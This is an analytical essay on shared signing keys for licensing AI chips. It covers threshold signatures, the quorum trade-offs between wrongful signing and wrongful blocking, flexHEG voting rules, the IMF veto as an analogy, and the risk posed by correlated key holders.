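# Collusion, coercion and capture among the holders of shared AI chip keys

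## How an AI chip licence works and how its signing key can be shared

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic that large AI models need, and developers train the most capable models on many thousands of them at once. Governments that want some control over AI have taken an interest in these chips because they are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are files that can easily be copied. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is convenient to govern: large installations are easy to detect, suppliers can exclude a buyer, the quantity is easy to measure, and a small number of firms dominate key steps of the supply chain.

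Export controls act on chips at the point of sale, while a licensing scheme would control them throughout their working life. A chip would run normally only while it held an operating licence, which is a signed message that expires. Without a licence, the chip would stop or drop into a restricted mode. Whoever signs the licences therefore controls the chips, so some proposals would divide the power to sign among several key holders (states, institutions or persons) to prevent any of them from controlling the chips alone. No such scheme appears to be in operation. Whether one would survive bribery, threats and alliances among its key holders is unknown, and depends partly on how the signing works.

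### Keys, signatures and licences

A digital signature uses two numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key is a very large number that its owner picks at random and keeps secret. Calculating the public key from the private key takes a moment, but working out the private key from the public key would take any ordinary computer impossibly long. To sign a message, the owner combines it with the private key to produce another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the signature was made with the matching private key and nobody has altered the message since.

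This arrangement suits chips because checking and signing need different keys. A chip that stores only the public key can check that a licence is genuine, but an engineer who takes the chip apart finds nothing that would help to forge one. The authoriser holds the private key, so an attacker who cannot defeat the chip's circuits has to steal that key or influence the people who control it.

### One licence from request to expiry

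*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip built around this check. It would contain thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered among the ordinary logic. Each block would make its own check and control a basic but necessary operation, such as addition or data routing. Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use the equivalent of roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. With so many blocks, a thief physically tampering with the chip would have to defeat most of them without damaging the nearby logic.

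When the chip powers on, a block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls does not work. The block produces a random 128-bit number, a "nonce", from the electrical noise of a tiny oscillator. The chip gathers the nonces from all its blocks and sends them, probably through its owner, to the authoriser. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence valid only for that nonce, and returns the licence. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation then subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working until the chip receives a new licence.

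The random number, or nonce, stops an owner from recording one genuine licence and feeding it to the chip for ever. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. That makes about 3.65 trillion licences (Petrie's total is ten times higher, apparently by mistake), while there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible nonces. With either total, the chance that a new nonce matches one from an old licence is negligible.

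Petrie's chip locks by default, meaning that it stops when no new signature arrives. A chip that ran by default would need an "off" command to stop it, and the command might never reach a chip in an unknown building, behind shielding and without an internet connection. But when several parties share the key, locking by default also means that a holder can do harm simply by not signing. The harm comes sooner if the licence is shorter. Petrie suggests a validity of days, long enough to repair a broken connection, so a refusal to sign would begin to shut down chips within the week.

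Petrie leaves open who should make the decisions, but mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would permanently stop working, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If an attacker stole the key, they could issue unlimited licences, which would make the off-switch worthless. To prevent this, Petrie recommends a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate before anyone can use the key. A quorum protects against an outsider who breaks into one office, but not against holders who collude, and Petrie does not claim that it does.

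So far, this is only a design. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to develop and even longer to replace the chips already in use, and that operators of isolated data centres may dislike a chip that has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data for each round of licences.

### Two ways to share the key

In a t-of-n quorum, any t of the n key holders can produce a valid signature. In a 3-of-5 scheme, for example, any three of the five can sign. Engineers can build such a scheme in two ways, and the difference has political consequences.

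The simpler way is a multisignature. Each holder has its own complete private key, and the chip stores all five public keys and accepts a licence that carries at least three valid signatures. Anyone who sees the licence can tell who signed it. A multisignature needs some extra circuitry and is somewhat inflexible. Petrie's design fixes the public keys in the silicon, so a chip would accept the same five holders' keys for as long as it worked, no matter what happened to the holders.

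The other way is to have one private key and divide it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and a straight line is enough to explain it. Suppose the secret is 7. Draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at height 7, with a slope chosen at random, say 3:

y = 7 + 3x

Give the first holder the point on the line at x = 1, which has height 10. The second holder gets height 13 at x = 2, and the third gets height 16 at x = 3. Any two holders can lay a ruler through their points and read off where the line meets the axis. The first and third, for example, find a slope of (16 − 10) / (3 − 1) = 3, step back from 10 by 3, and arrive at 7. A single holder has one point, and through one point a line can run at any angle and meet the axis at any height. This is a 2-of-3 scheme. For a quorum of three the line becomes a parabola, which takes three points to fix, and in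 general a quorum of t needs a curve of degree t − 1:

f(x) = s + a<sub>1</sub>x + a<sub>2</sub>x² + … + a<sub>t−1</sub>x<sup>t−1</sup>

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Real systems do the arithmetic on remainders after division by a large prime number. In ordinary whole numbers a share can leak a little (the first holder above, knowing that the slope was positive, could rule out any secret of 10 or more). With remainders, t − 1 shares together reveal nothing at all.

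Shamir's method on its own has an awkward moment. To sign anything, the holders must bring their shares together and rebuild the key, and whoever operates the machine on which they do so can keep a copy. Threshold signatures remove that step. They exploit the fact that the secret is a weighted sum of the shares. For the points at x = 1 and x = 3 the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 16 is again 7. In one common family of signatures, which goes back to the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, the essential part of the signature is

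z = r + c·s

where s is the private key, r is a one-time random number and c is a number that anyone can compute from the message and from public data. The holders share r in the same way as s. Each then works out this formula on its own shares, and the weighted sum of the results is the finished signature.

As an example with small numbers, suppose r is 4, shared along the line 4 + 2x, and c is 5. The first holder has a key share of 10 and an r share of 6, and computes 6 + 5 × 10 = 56. The third has a key share of 16 and an r share of 10, and computes 10 + 5 × 16 = 90. Then 1.5 × 56 − 0.5 × 90 = 39, which equals 4 + 5 × 7, the signature that the whole key would have given, although nobody assembled the key. The holders can also generate the key jointly at the outset, so that it never exists in one place. The algorithm in Petrie's main design, ECDSA, involves a division that is harder to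 split among the holders, so a threshold version needs extra rounds of messages between them. The chip is unaffected in either case, because it receives an ordinary signature and tests it against a single public key.

In the usual threshold schemes, the finished signature looks the same whichever holders took part, so outsiders cannot tell who signed unless the holders keep a separate record. A multisignature shows which holders signed. In both cases, any group of holders that meets the threshold, t, can sign whatever it likes, while a smaller group cannot sign anything. Neither kind of signature shows why the holders signed, and a licence is equally valid mathematically whether or not they took bribes.

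### What the holders would share

"Sharing the key" can refer to several different powers, and a holder's position changes with the power in question.

| Power | If enough holders sign | If too few sign |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing operating licences | Chips run for a further period | Chips stop, or run in a restricted mode |
| Changing the rules | New rules apply to every governed chip | The old rules stay |
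| Extending the life of the current rules | The rules continue past their expiry date | Chips fall back to a baseline ruleset, a restricted mode |
| Approving a large training run | One project goes ahead | That project waits, and other work continues |

A holder who refuses to change the rules keeps things as they are, whereas one who refuses to issue a licence or extend the current rules disrupts them, perhaps for every user in the world. The same 3-of-5 quorum can therefore be a cautious choice for one purpose and a dangerous one for another, and a sensible designer might set a different number for each. In FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a proposed tamper-proof enclosure and processor that would check or enforce rules on an AI chip, the holders would vote on the rules themselves. Petrie's design mainly covers licences, though Petrie suggests that later versions could permit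 only particular models or approved workloads, which would make licensing close to approving individual projects.

Sastry and colleagues list "preventing risky training runs via multiparty control" among the ways to enforce rules through hardware, along with physical limits on the networking between chips and remote enforcement on the chip itself. Under multiparty control, a developer who wanted to train a potentially dangerous model would need the consent of more than one party before the computing power became available. The paper offers its mechanisms as illustrations, and its nineteen authors differ widely over which of them, if any, would be desirable.

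They compare chip licences to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s because it feared that an officer, an ally or a thief might use a weapon without orders. In both cases, the device won't work until the right people consent, even if someone else has physical control of it.

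Permissive action links show that hardware can make use depend on consent, but beyond that they are a fairly weak precedent for AI chip licences. They protect a limited stock of nuclear weapons that one government owns and guards. Those weapons are normally locked, so refusing to unlock one on an ordinary day disrupts nothing. AI chips run around the clock, most of them belong to companies, and a refusal would cost their owners money from the first hour. The people who handle nuclear codes also answer to a single chain of command, whereas the holders of an international chip key might be rival states with no common superior. The precedent therefore offers little guidance on what happens when those who must consent want different things.

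Requiring shared consent can concentrate power as well as spread it. Suppose that five states must all agree before anyone begins a very large training run. No state can then rush ahead alone, which spreads power, but each can also stop the other four. If one of them has already trained a model well ahead of the rest, it can refuse every later request and keep its lead indefinitely, so the veto is more valuable to that state than to any of the others. Sastry and colleagues count centralisation and concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through computing hardware, and they recommend that any control come with substantive and procedural safeguards.

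### Where US law stands in December 2026

Nothing before Congress goes nearly so far. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, targets smuggling. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, originally wanted regulators to track exported chips and stop those without a proper export licence from booting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. An early version of the bill would also have required the Department of Commerce to assess whether further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch, were necessary, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's critical analysis, *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*.

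In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a more modest version as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Department require that exported AI chips carry a mechanism for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. On-site inventories would qualify, as would attestations from a company headquartered in the United States or a signal that the chip exchanges with a trusted server. Chips inside the United States are exempt. The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", though this wording does not forbid one.

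A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill also included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to be included in the final defence package, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress had not yet released or passed that package. The Act was likely to become law, since a defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but chipmakers had lobbied hard against such measures before.

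According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the Act would let the authorities locate a chip but not disable one found where it should not be. To fill that gap, Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and each would have to verify its licence before connecting.

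Both are national measures, and neither involves a shared key. Under the amendment, the Secretary of Commerce would consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but they would not sign licences. Foster's proposal, as Infobae describes it, mentions no second signatory, American or foreign. It could still matter for shared keys, because chips that already checked a licence from one authority would need only a modest redesign to require signatures from several. Persuading the US government to give up sole control would be harder.

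If a government ever did so, the scheme could fail in three ways that the mathematics of signatures cannot prevent. Collusion is an agreement among key holders to sign or block together against the scheme's purpose. Coercion is the use or threat of harm to make a holder sign or refuse. Capture is a lasting shift of a key-holding body towards the interests of those it should oversee.

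## How the quorum decides who can act and who can block

The quorum determines how many holders of a shared chip key someone must win over, whether by agreement, money or threats, to misuse it. The number needed to produce an illegitimate signature is usually different from the number needed to block a legitimate one.

### Signing and blocking coalitions

In a t-of-n quorum, any t holders form a signing coalition. If b holders refuse to sign, the other n − b can still sign unless there are fewer than t of them. Any group of at least n − t + 1 holders can therefore prevent signing, and is called a blocking coalition.

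For seven holders, the numbers are as follows.

| Signatures needed (t) | Smallest signing coalition | Smallest blocking coalition | Chance that a signature fails by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | about 1 in a billion |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 30% |

In every row the two coalition sizes add up to eight, and in general they add up to n + 1. With each extra signature the designer requires, it takes one more holder to produce a wrongful signature and one fewer to block a proper one. To withstand f corrupt holders, whether they try to sign improperly or to block, t must be at least f + 1 and at most n − f, which is possible only when n is at least 2f + 1. Seven holders can therefore withstand three corrupt ones among them, but only if t is four. At t = 5 the scheme withstands four holders who want to sign something improper, but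 three who refuse to sign can block it.

The last column is included because a chip cannot tell a holder who refuses to sign from one who is absent. Its figures are based on the assumption that each holder independently fails to sign one time in twenty, perhaps because of a power cut or a change of government, and that nobody tries again. When all seven must sign, three attempts in ten fail even if no holder refuses.

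### What happens when nobody signs

If chips lock by default, a coalition large enough to block signing can switch them off by withholding its signatures. Switching off chips that run by default requires a signed command, so the coalition must be large enough to sign one.

| Aim | Chips lock by default | Chips run by default |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a dangerous chip running | t holders sign its licence | n − t + 1 holders refuse to sign the "off" command |
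| Switch off a legitimate chip | n − t + 1 holders refuse to sign its licence | t holders sign an "off" command |

With a quorum of five out of seven, three holders can shut down a legitimate chip that locks by default, but keeping a dangerous one running takes five. If the chip runs by default, it takes five holders to shut down a legitimate chip, but only three to keep a dangerous one running. A high quorum therefore protects against wrongful licences in the first design and wrongful shutdowns in the second, so a designer who copies a quorum from one to the other gets the opposite of the protection they wanted.

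Chips that run until the key holders sign an "off" command look safer for honest users, but a dishonest owner can keep that command from arriving. Chips that lock unless the holders renew a licence don't have this gap, but they let holders shut chips down by doing nothing. That is easier to excuse than signing an "off" command, because holders can blame a lapsed licence on a broken machine or a slow parliament, while a signed command can later be held against them.

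### How flexHEG would divide the decisions

The flexHEG proposal is the most detailed published attempt to choose different quorums for different decisions. A "guarantee processor" would sit inside the tamper-proof enclosure, between the AI chip and everything outside, and run firmware that could contain the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) leaves open who sets those rules, with candidates ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works out how a group of states might set them.

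In the basic configuration, each change to the rules is a firmware update that every approver must sign. The approvers would be a small set of major states or blocs, whose public keys the manufacturer would put into the guarantee processor during assembly. Each update would have its own expiry date, perhaps three months away, tracked by a clock on the device. After that date, the device would lock down or fall back to a baseline ruleset. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, could prevent this by extending the current one. Aarne and Petrie separately suggest that an operating licence from any one of a set of major states could be enough.

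With three states, the numbers are:

| Decision | Signatures needed | Holders who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rules | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Extend the current rules | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| License a chip | 1 of 3 | 3 |

### Changing the rules by unanimous consent

Unanimity protects each approver from rules that the others might write against it, but it also lets an approver that profits from a loophole refuse to close it. Aarne and Petrie point out that the most risk-tolerant approver in effect sets the risk tolerance of the whole system. A larger set of approvers is likely to include a more risk-tolerant one and will take longer to agree.

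They describe a worse case, in which one state secretly discovers a flaw that lets it free many chips from the rules. If that state is an approver, it can also refuse to sign any change to the rules. It then becomes the only state the rules do not bind, and the others may take drastic action to stop it from using that advantage.

The expiry date makes the veto much more dangerous. A single refusal would prevent the rules from being extended, which would lock every governed chip in the world within about three months. Most approvers would hesitate to refuse because their own chips would stop too, but an approver that had already broken the locks on its own chips would not have that reason.

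Aarne and Petrie also consider treating this veto as a virtue. They suggest one could argue that if AI development could endanger everyone, it should continue only while all the major stakeholders consent. The idea is easier to defend if the veto covers only chips used for research, while chips that run existing AI services fall back to the baseline ruleset. A hospital would then keep its diagnostic software during a dispute among governments.

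### Extending the rules by majority

If two of three approvers can extend the current rules, shutting everything down takes two approvers instead of one. Aarne and Petrie describe how two approvers could refuse to sign an extension until the third met their demands. They add that some people might welcome this leverage, since the two could demand higher safety standards or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

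The two states could carry out this threat without stopping their own chips, because an extension needs only two signatures. They could sign one privately, install it in their own data centres and keep it from the third state, so that only the third state's chips would stop. If an extension works on any chip, as the proposal seems to assume, they would have to guard the file closely, since one leaked copy would let the third state run its chips again. Even with that risk, the option of signing privately makes the hostage case more serious than a threat of mutual shutdown. The same two could also agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for themselves, which is a form of double signing.

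A majority can also keep an old rule in force when a minority wants to end it. Suppose a state accepts a permissive update because it expects to renegotiate in three months. The other two states can keep extending that update. Unanimity lets the state block new rules, but it doesn't let the state end a rule it has already signed.

How much a majority rule helps depends on the number of approvers. With five, three must sign an extension and three can block it. With four, a majority is still three, so two can block. With two, a majority is both of them, so either can shut down the system alone, as if there were no special rule for extensions. Aarne and Petrie test the stability of their agreements on a model with two rival states or blocs, where the majority rule makes no difference. To prevent a shutdown by one side, the rivals would have to let either one extend the rules alone, which Aarne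 and Petrie mention as the simplest option. But either could then keep the old rules going after both had agreed to tighten them.

The baseline ruleset would reduce the damage that a blocking coalition can do, because it would always permit computation on a small enough scale. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. They think extensions might be unnecessary if it also covered most uses outside research. But they say this would be very hard to build into early versions, and that major states would probably still not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

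The alternative is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to build one is to remove the expiry dates, so that owners install only the updates they like. No coalition could then switch off a chip by refusing to sign, but no coalition could tighten the rules when a new danger appeared either, or make owners fix a security flaw that benefited them.

### Licences that any one state can sign

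When any one of several states can license a chip, a licence is withheld only if all of them refuse. This quorum protects against wrongful shutdown better than any other. Aarne and Petrie present it as a protection against abuse, because no government could disable a rival's chips by refusing to sign. The rival could go to another signatory, or sign for itself if it was one.

An any-one rule also gives the weakest protection against wrongful licensing, because a smuggler needs only one careless or corrupt signatory and a thief needs only one stolen key. If each state has a one-in-ten chance of being willing to license a dangerous buyer, and the states decide independently, the buyer has a 27% chance of finding a willing signatory among three states and a 52% chance among seven. If four of the seven had to sign, the chance would be about 0.3%. Adding signatories to an any-one rule therefore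 weakens this protection, although it may look like broader oversight.

The any-one rule also conflicts with another use that Aarne and Petrie propose for licences. They worry that a government might divert chips to a secret data centre and report them as lost. If the chips needed licences, other states could be reassured that nobody would renew the missing chips' licences. But under this rule, a government that was itself a signatory could license its own "lost" chips. To prevent this, at least one other state would have to sign too, and then states could again block each other's chips.

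### Why large states would want a veto

Aarne and Petrie's main alternative to unanimity is a vote in which a new rule would need k votes out of n, and some states could have more votes than others. They expect major states to resist any version in which other states can outvote them. They know of no mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules, so a winning coalition could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. It might do this because of a political quarrel, or to make the leading AI developer share its technology. A state with a lot to lose would therefore bargain for enough votes to block any rule on its own.

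According to Aarne and Petrie, a state needs n − k votes to block a rule, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass it (t in the earlier tables). The correct figure is n − k + 1. With seven votes and a threshold of five, a state with two votes can't block a rule because the other five votes are enough to pass it, so it needs three. The error is easier to see under unanimity, where n − k is zero and their formula would give a veto to a state with no votes.

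The corrected figure also limits how many states can have a veto. With 100 votes and a threshold of 67, blocking takes 34 votes, so at most two states can have a veto. For three states to have one, the threshold must be at least 68, and at exactly 68 they need 99 of the 100 votes. At a threshold of 85, blocking takes only 16 votes. Three major states could then each have a veto and leave 52 votes for everyone else, but any group of smaller states with a total of 16 votes could also block.

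If no state had a veto, a supermajority could overrule a powerful state, which might stop it from using AI to dominate the others. Aarne and Petrie think states might accept such a rule if they were unsure enough which of them would become that powerful. This seems unlikely to persuade a state that already leads in AI, because it can guess that it would be the powerful one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states share a single approver's seat.

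### Votes and voting power

Giving one key holder more votes than another is technically easy. A holder with three votes receives three shares of the key instead of one. It is harder to judge how much influence those votes give, because influence does not rise in proportion to the number of votes. In the early Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, for example, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* (Leech, 2002) notes that Luxembourg's vote never made any difference before 1973.

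The Banzhaf index is a common way to measure such influence. A holder is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without it. If η<sub>i</sub> is the number of winning groups to which holder i is critical, the index is that number divided by the total for all holders:

β<sub>i</sub> = η<sub>i</sub> / (η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + … + η<sub>n</sub>)

Four hypothetical states share seven votes. A has three, B has two, and C and D have one each. If four votes are needed, there are eight winning groups: AB, AC, AD, ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and ABCD. A is critical to six of them, all except BCD and ABCD. B is critical only to AB and BCD, C only to AC and BCD, and D only to AD and BCD. The total is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12, so A has an index of 50% with 43% of the votes. B, C and D each have an index of 17%, so B's second vote gives it no extra power.

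A change in the threshold alters these figures while everyone's votes stay the same.

| Votes needed | A (3 votes) | B (2 votes) | C (1 vote) | D (1 vote) | Winning groups, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 8 |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 5 |
| 6 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3 |
| 7 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

At a threshold of five votes, A gains a veto, because three votes are then enough to block. Its index stays at 50%, but the kind of power it has changes greatly. The sociologist James Coleman measured the power to prevent action separately from the power to initiate it. At a threshold of four, A can make six of the eight winning groups lose by leaving, and six of the eight losing groups win by joining. At five, it can make every winning group lose, but only five of the 11 losing groups win. At seven, it can still make the only winning group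 lose, but can make just one of the 15 losing groups win. Once A has a veto, raising the threshold gives it no more power to block and makes it harder for A to get anything passed.

### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, has faced this trade-off for 80 years. Its members' votes depend largely on their financial contributions. Most decisions of its Board of Governors need a simple majority, but some of the most important need 85% of the votes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) puts the United States' share at 16.49%. The other members cannot reach 85% without the United States, so it can block these decisions alone. In October 2026, GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* still put the American share at roughly 16% and described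 it as an effective veto.

The United States wanted a veto from the beginning. In the negotiations that created the IMF in the 1940s, Leech recounts, it expected to hold 33% of the votes and proposed a four-fifths majority for major decisions. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that a group of smaller countries could then block American proposals too, but the Americans got their special majorities. They have since let their share fall to make room for new members while protecting the veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). An amendment to the IMF's founding treaty must be accepted by three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*, so the United States could also block any attempt to lower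 the threshold.

Leech's calculations, based on the votes in 1999, support Keynes. He found that the 85% rule left the United States with little power except to block decisions, and advised it to support simple majorities if it wanted more influence. Petróczy's more recent figures show the same pattern. With a simple majority, the United States has a Banzhaf index of 23.26%, well above its share of the votes. At 85%, its index is only 2.91%, the same as for Japan, China and Germany, none of which has much more than 6% of the votes.

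This last figure can mislead because the index treats every possible group of members as equally likely. Few of those groups reach 85%, and most that do only narrowly exceed it, so losing either Germany or the United States would leave nearly all of them short. In practice, governments consult before they vote, and the proposals that reach a vote tend to have broad support. The United States can stop a proposal that every other member supports, but Germany cannot. For a chip key, the blocking number is therefore a better guide to who could cause a shutdown, while the index is more useful for everyday decisions with a moderate threshold.

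Leech adds that the IMF rarely holds a contested vote. Its members know how such a vote would turn out and bargain accordingly. A key holder with a veto might likewise get its way for years without refusing to sign.

A member can also delay a change without opposing it. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% increase in every member's contribution, which leaves the balance of votes much as it was. Members then had to consent formally. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) proposed giving them more time, and in August 2026 the deadline moved again, to 15 November (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). The United States was among the members that had not consented, though the president's budget request had asked Congress to approve the increase (Bretton Woods Committee, *Understanding IMF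 Quota Reform*). In April 2026 the head of the IMF still hoped that Congress would do so (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*).

The IMF could wait because the old contributions stayed in place and it went on lending, like a chip that runs by default. Its experience is therefore a fair guide to how a veto over rule changes might work, but a poor one to operating licences or rules that expire. Firmware that expired every three months would have expired ten times between the governors' vote and the August extension.

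## Why holders who share loyalties count as fewer holders

The failure rates given earlier for seven holders assume that each holder fails independently of the others. The security proof of a threshold signature does not need this assumption. It guarantees that nobody can forge a signature while fewer than t holders are corrupt, but it doesn't show how likely t holders are to become corrupt. People usually estimate that by multiplying the holders' individual risks, which is correct only if one holder's corruption makes another's no more likely. Allied governments don't meet that condition, nor do employees of the same company.

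A holder might misuse its share of the key because of a bribe, a threat or loyalty to an ally, or someone might steal the share and use it. In the calculations that follow, a holder "falls" if any of these happens.

### Nine holders in blocs

Suppose that nine holders share a key, any five can sign, and each has a 10% chance of falling during the life of a chip. If they fall independently, the chance that exactly five fall is the number of ways to choose five holders out of nine, times the chance that those five fall and the other four do not:

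126 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> × 0.9<sup>4</sup> = 0.083%

Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine brings the total to 0.09%, or about one in 1,100.

If the nine holders form three blocs of three, whose members are always compromised together, each holder's own risk is still 10%. One bloc can supply only three of the five signatures needed, so a wrongful signature requires at least two compromised blocs. The chance of that is 3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 2.8%, about 31 times the risk with nine independent holders. If five of the nine belong to a single bloc, that bloc can sign without help and the other four cannot sign without it. The risk is then 10%, the same as if one holder had the whole key.

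In each of the three cases, an average of 0.9 holders are compromised. Blocs make it more likely that many holders are compromised at once, but also that none are. The chance that none are compromised is 73% with three blocs and 39% with independent holders. A scheme whose holders are closely tied may therefore go years without a compromised holder and look safer than it is.

The quorum changes the comparison.

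| Signatures needed | Wrongful signing, independent | Wrongful signing, three blocs | Wrongful blocking, independent | Wrongful blocking, three blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 2.8% | 0.09% | 2.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 27.1% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.0000001% | 0.1% | 61.3% | 27.1% |

With a quorum of seven, all three blocs must take part to sign wrongfully, but any one bloc can block signing. Raising the quorum from five to seven makes wrongful signing about 300 times less likely if the holders are independent, but only 28 times less likely if they are in blocs. It also results in a more than one-in-four chance that somebody blocks. Raising the quorum from seven to nine gives no further protection against wrongful signing by the blocs.

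The last row also shows that shared loyalties can somewhat reduce the risk when a single holder can block. Nine independent holders offer nine separate chances of misuse, while three blocs offer only three. Shared loyalties increase the risk where misuse takes several holders.

### Common causes and the effective number of holders

Real blocs are looser than this, since allies sometimes go their own way. Reliability engineers have a simple model for partial correlation, because a nuclear plant with three backup pumps is in trouble if one flood can disable all three. In the beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that hit every component at once, and the rest are independent. For key holders who each fall with probability p, the chance of a wrongful signature is roughly

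βp + (1 − βp) × Q

where Q is the chance that at least t holders fall independently, each with probability (1 − β)p.

With nine holders, a quorum of five and p at 10%, the independent risk was 0.09%. The risk doubles to 0.18% if only one fall in a hundred has a shared cause, and rises to 1.05% if one in ten does. The first term, βp, doesn't depend on the number of holders or the quorum, so changing them cannot bring the risk below βp. With β at 10%, the risk stays at about 1% even if all nine must sign.

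Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, and their generic values for machinery are often between 1% and 10%. Nobody has such records for the holders of a chip key. The machinery values may also understate the risk, because an attacker, unlike a flood, deliberately looks for weaknesses that holders share. The model also assumes that a shared cause affects every holder, which fits a flaw in a device that all nine holders bought but not an alliance among three of them.

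Statisticians use another shortcut, which converts correlated holders into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between pairs of holders, 0 if they fall independently and 1 if they always fall together. With three blocs of three, nine of the 36 pairs belong to the same bloc, so ρ is 0.25 and the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3, the number of blocs. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. If the average correlation is 0.1, nine holders count as five, a hundred count as about nine, and no number of holders can count as more than ten.

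The effective number is a poor guide to choosing a quorum, though. It is 2.8 for one bloc of five plus four independent holders, almost the same as for three blocs of three. With a quorum of five, the risk of a wrongful signature is 10% in the first arrangement and 2.8% in the second. An average correlation doesn't show whether the correlated holders can reach the quorum by themselves.

### Listing the groups that could fall together

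Cryptographers have a more exact tool that uses no probabilities, called an adversary structure. It lists every group whose members could all cheat together without breaking the scheme. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-Party Computation* credits the idea to Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer, who adapted it in 1997 from earlier work on access structures, the lists of groups allowed to sign. In *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation*, Hirt and Maurer (2000) applied it to computations that several parties carry out jointly without trusting one another.

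Q2, one of two conditions that determine what is possible, requires that no two groups on the list together include every holder. If one group on the list refuses to sign, the remaining holders of a shared key must be able to issue a legitimate licence without it. But if those remaining holders could also all fall together, they could issue a wrongful licence just as easily. When any f holders might fall, Q2 becomes the familiar rule that the number of holders, n, must be at least 2f + 1.

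The list becomes useful when holders differ. Suppose there are five holders, and A, B and C are close allies who could all fall together. D and E could each fall, but they are rivals of each other and of the allies, so no two of these three camps would fall at the same time. No fixed number of signatures works as a quorum, because it would have to be at least four to stop the allies from signing alone and at most two to let D and E sign if the allies refuse. But Q2 is satisfied, because any two camps leave out the third, and requiring signatures from at least two camps does work. The allies then can't sign alone, D and E can sign without them, and if D refuses, E can sign with any of the allies. Standard methods of secret sharing can enforce this rule. If D and E could also fall together, however, the allies and the D–E pair would include everyone, and no rule would be both safe and workable.

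The stricter condition, Q3, is that no three groups on the list may together include every holder. It matters when holders must never approve two conflicting things, such as a tighter set of rules and a secret extension of the old ones. In the five-holder example, the three camps include everyone, so Q3 fails. The corrupt allies could sign the new rules with D and the extension with E. Two contradictory sets of rules would then be valid, even though D and E were honest and each signed only one document. Q2 is enough for ordinary operating licences, which don't contradict one another, but rule changes need Q3 or a separate way to detect double signing. With plain counts, Q3 requires at least 3f + 1 holders.

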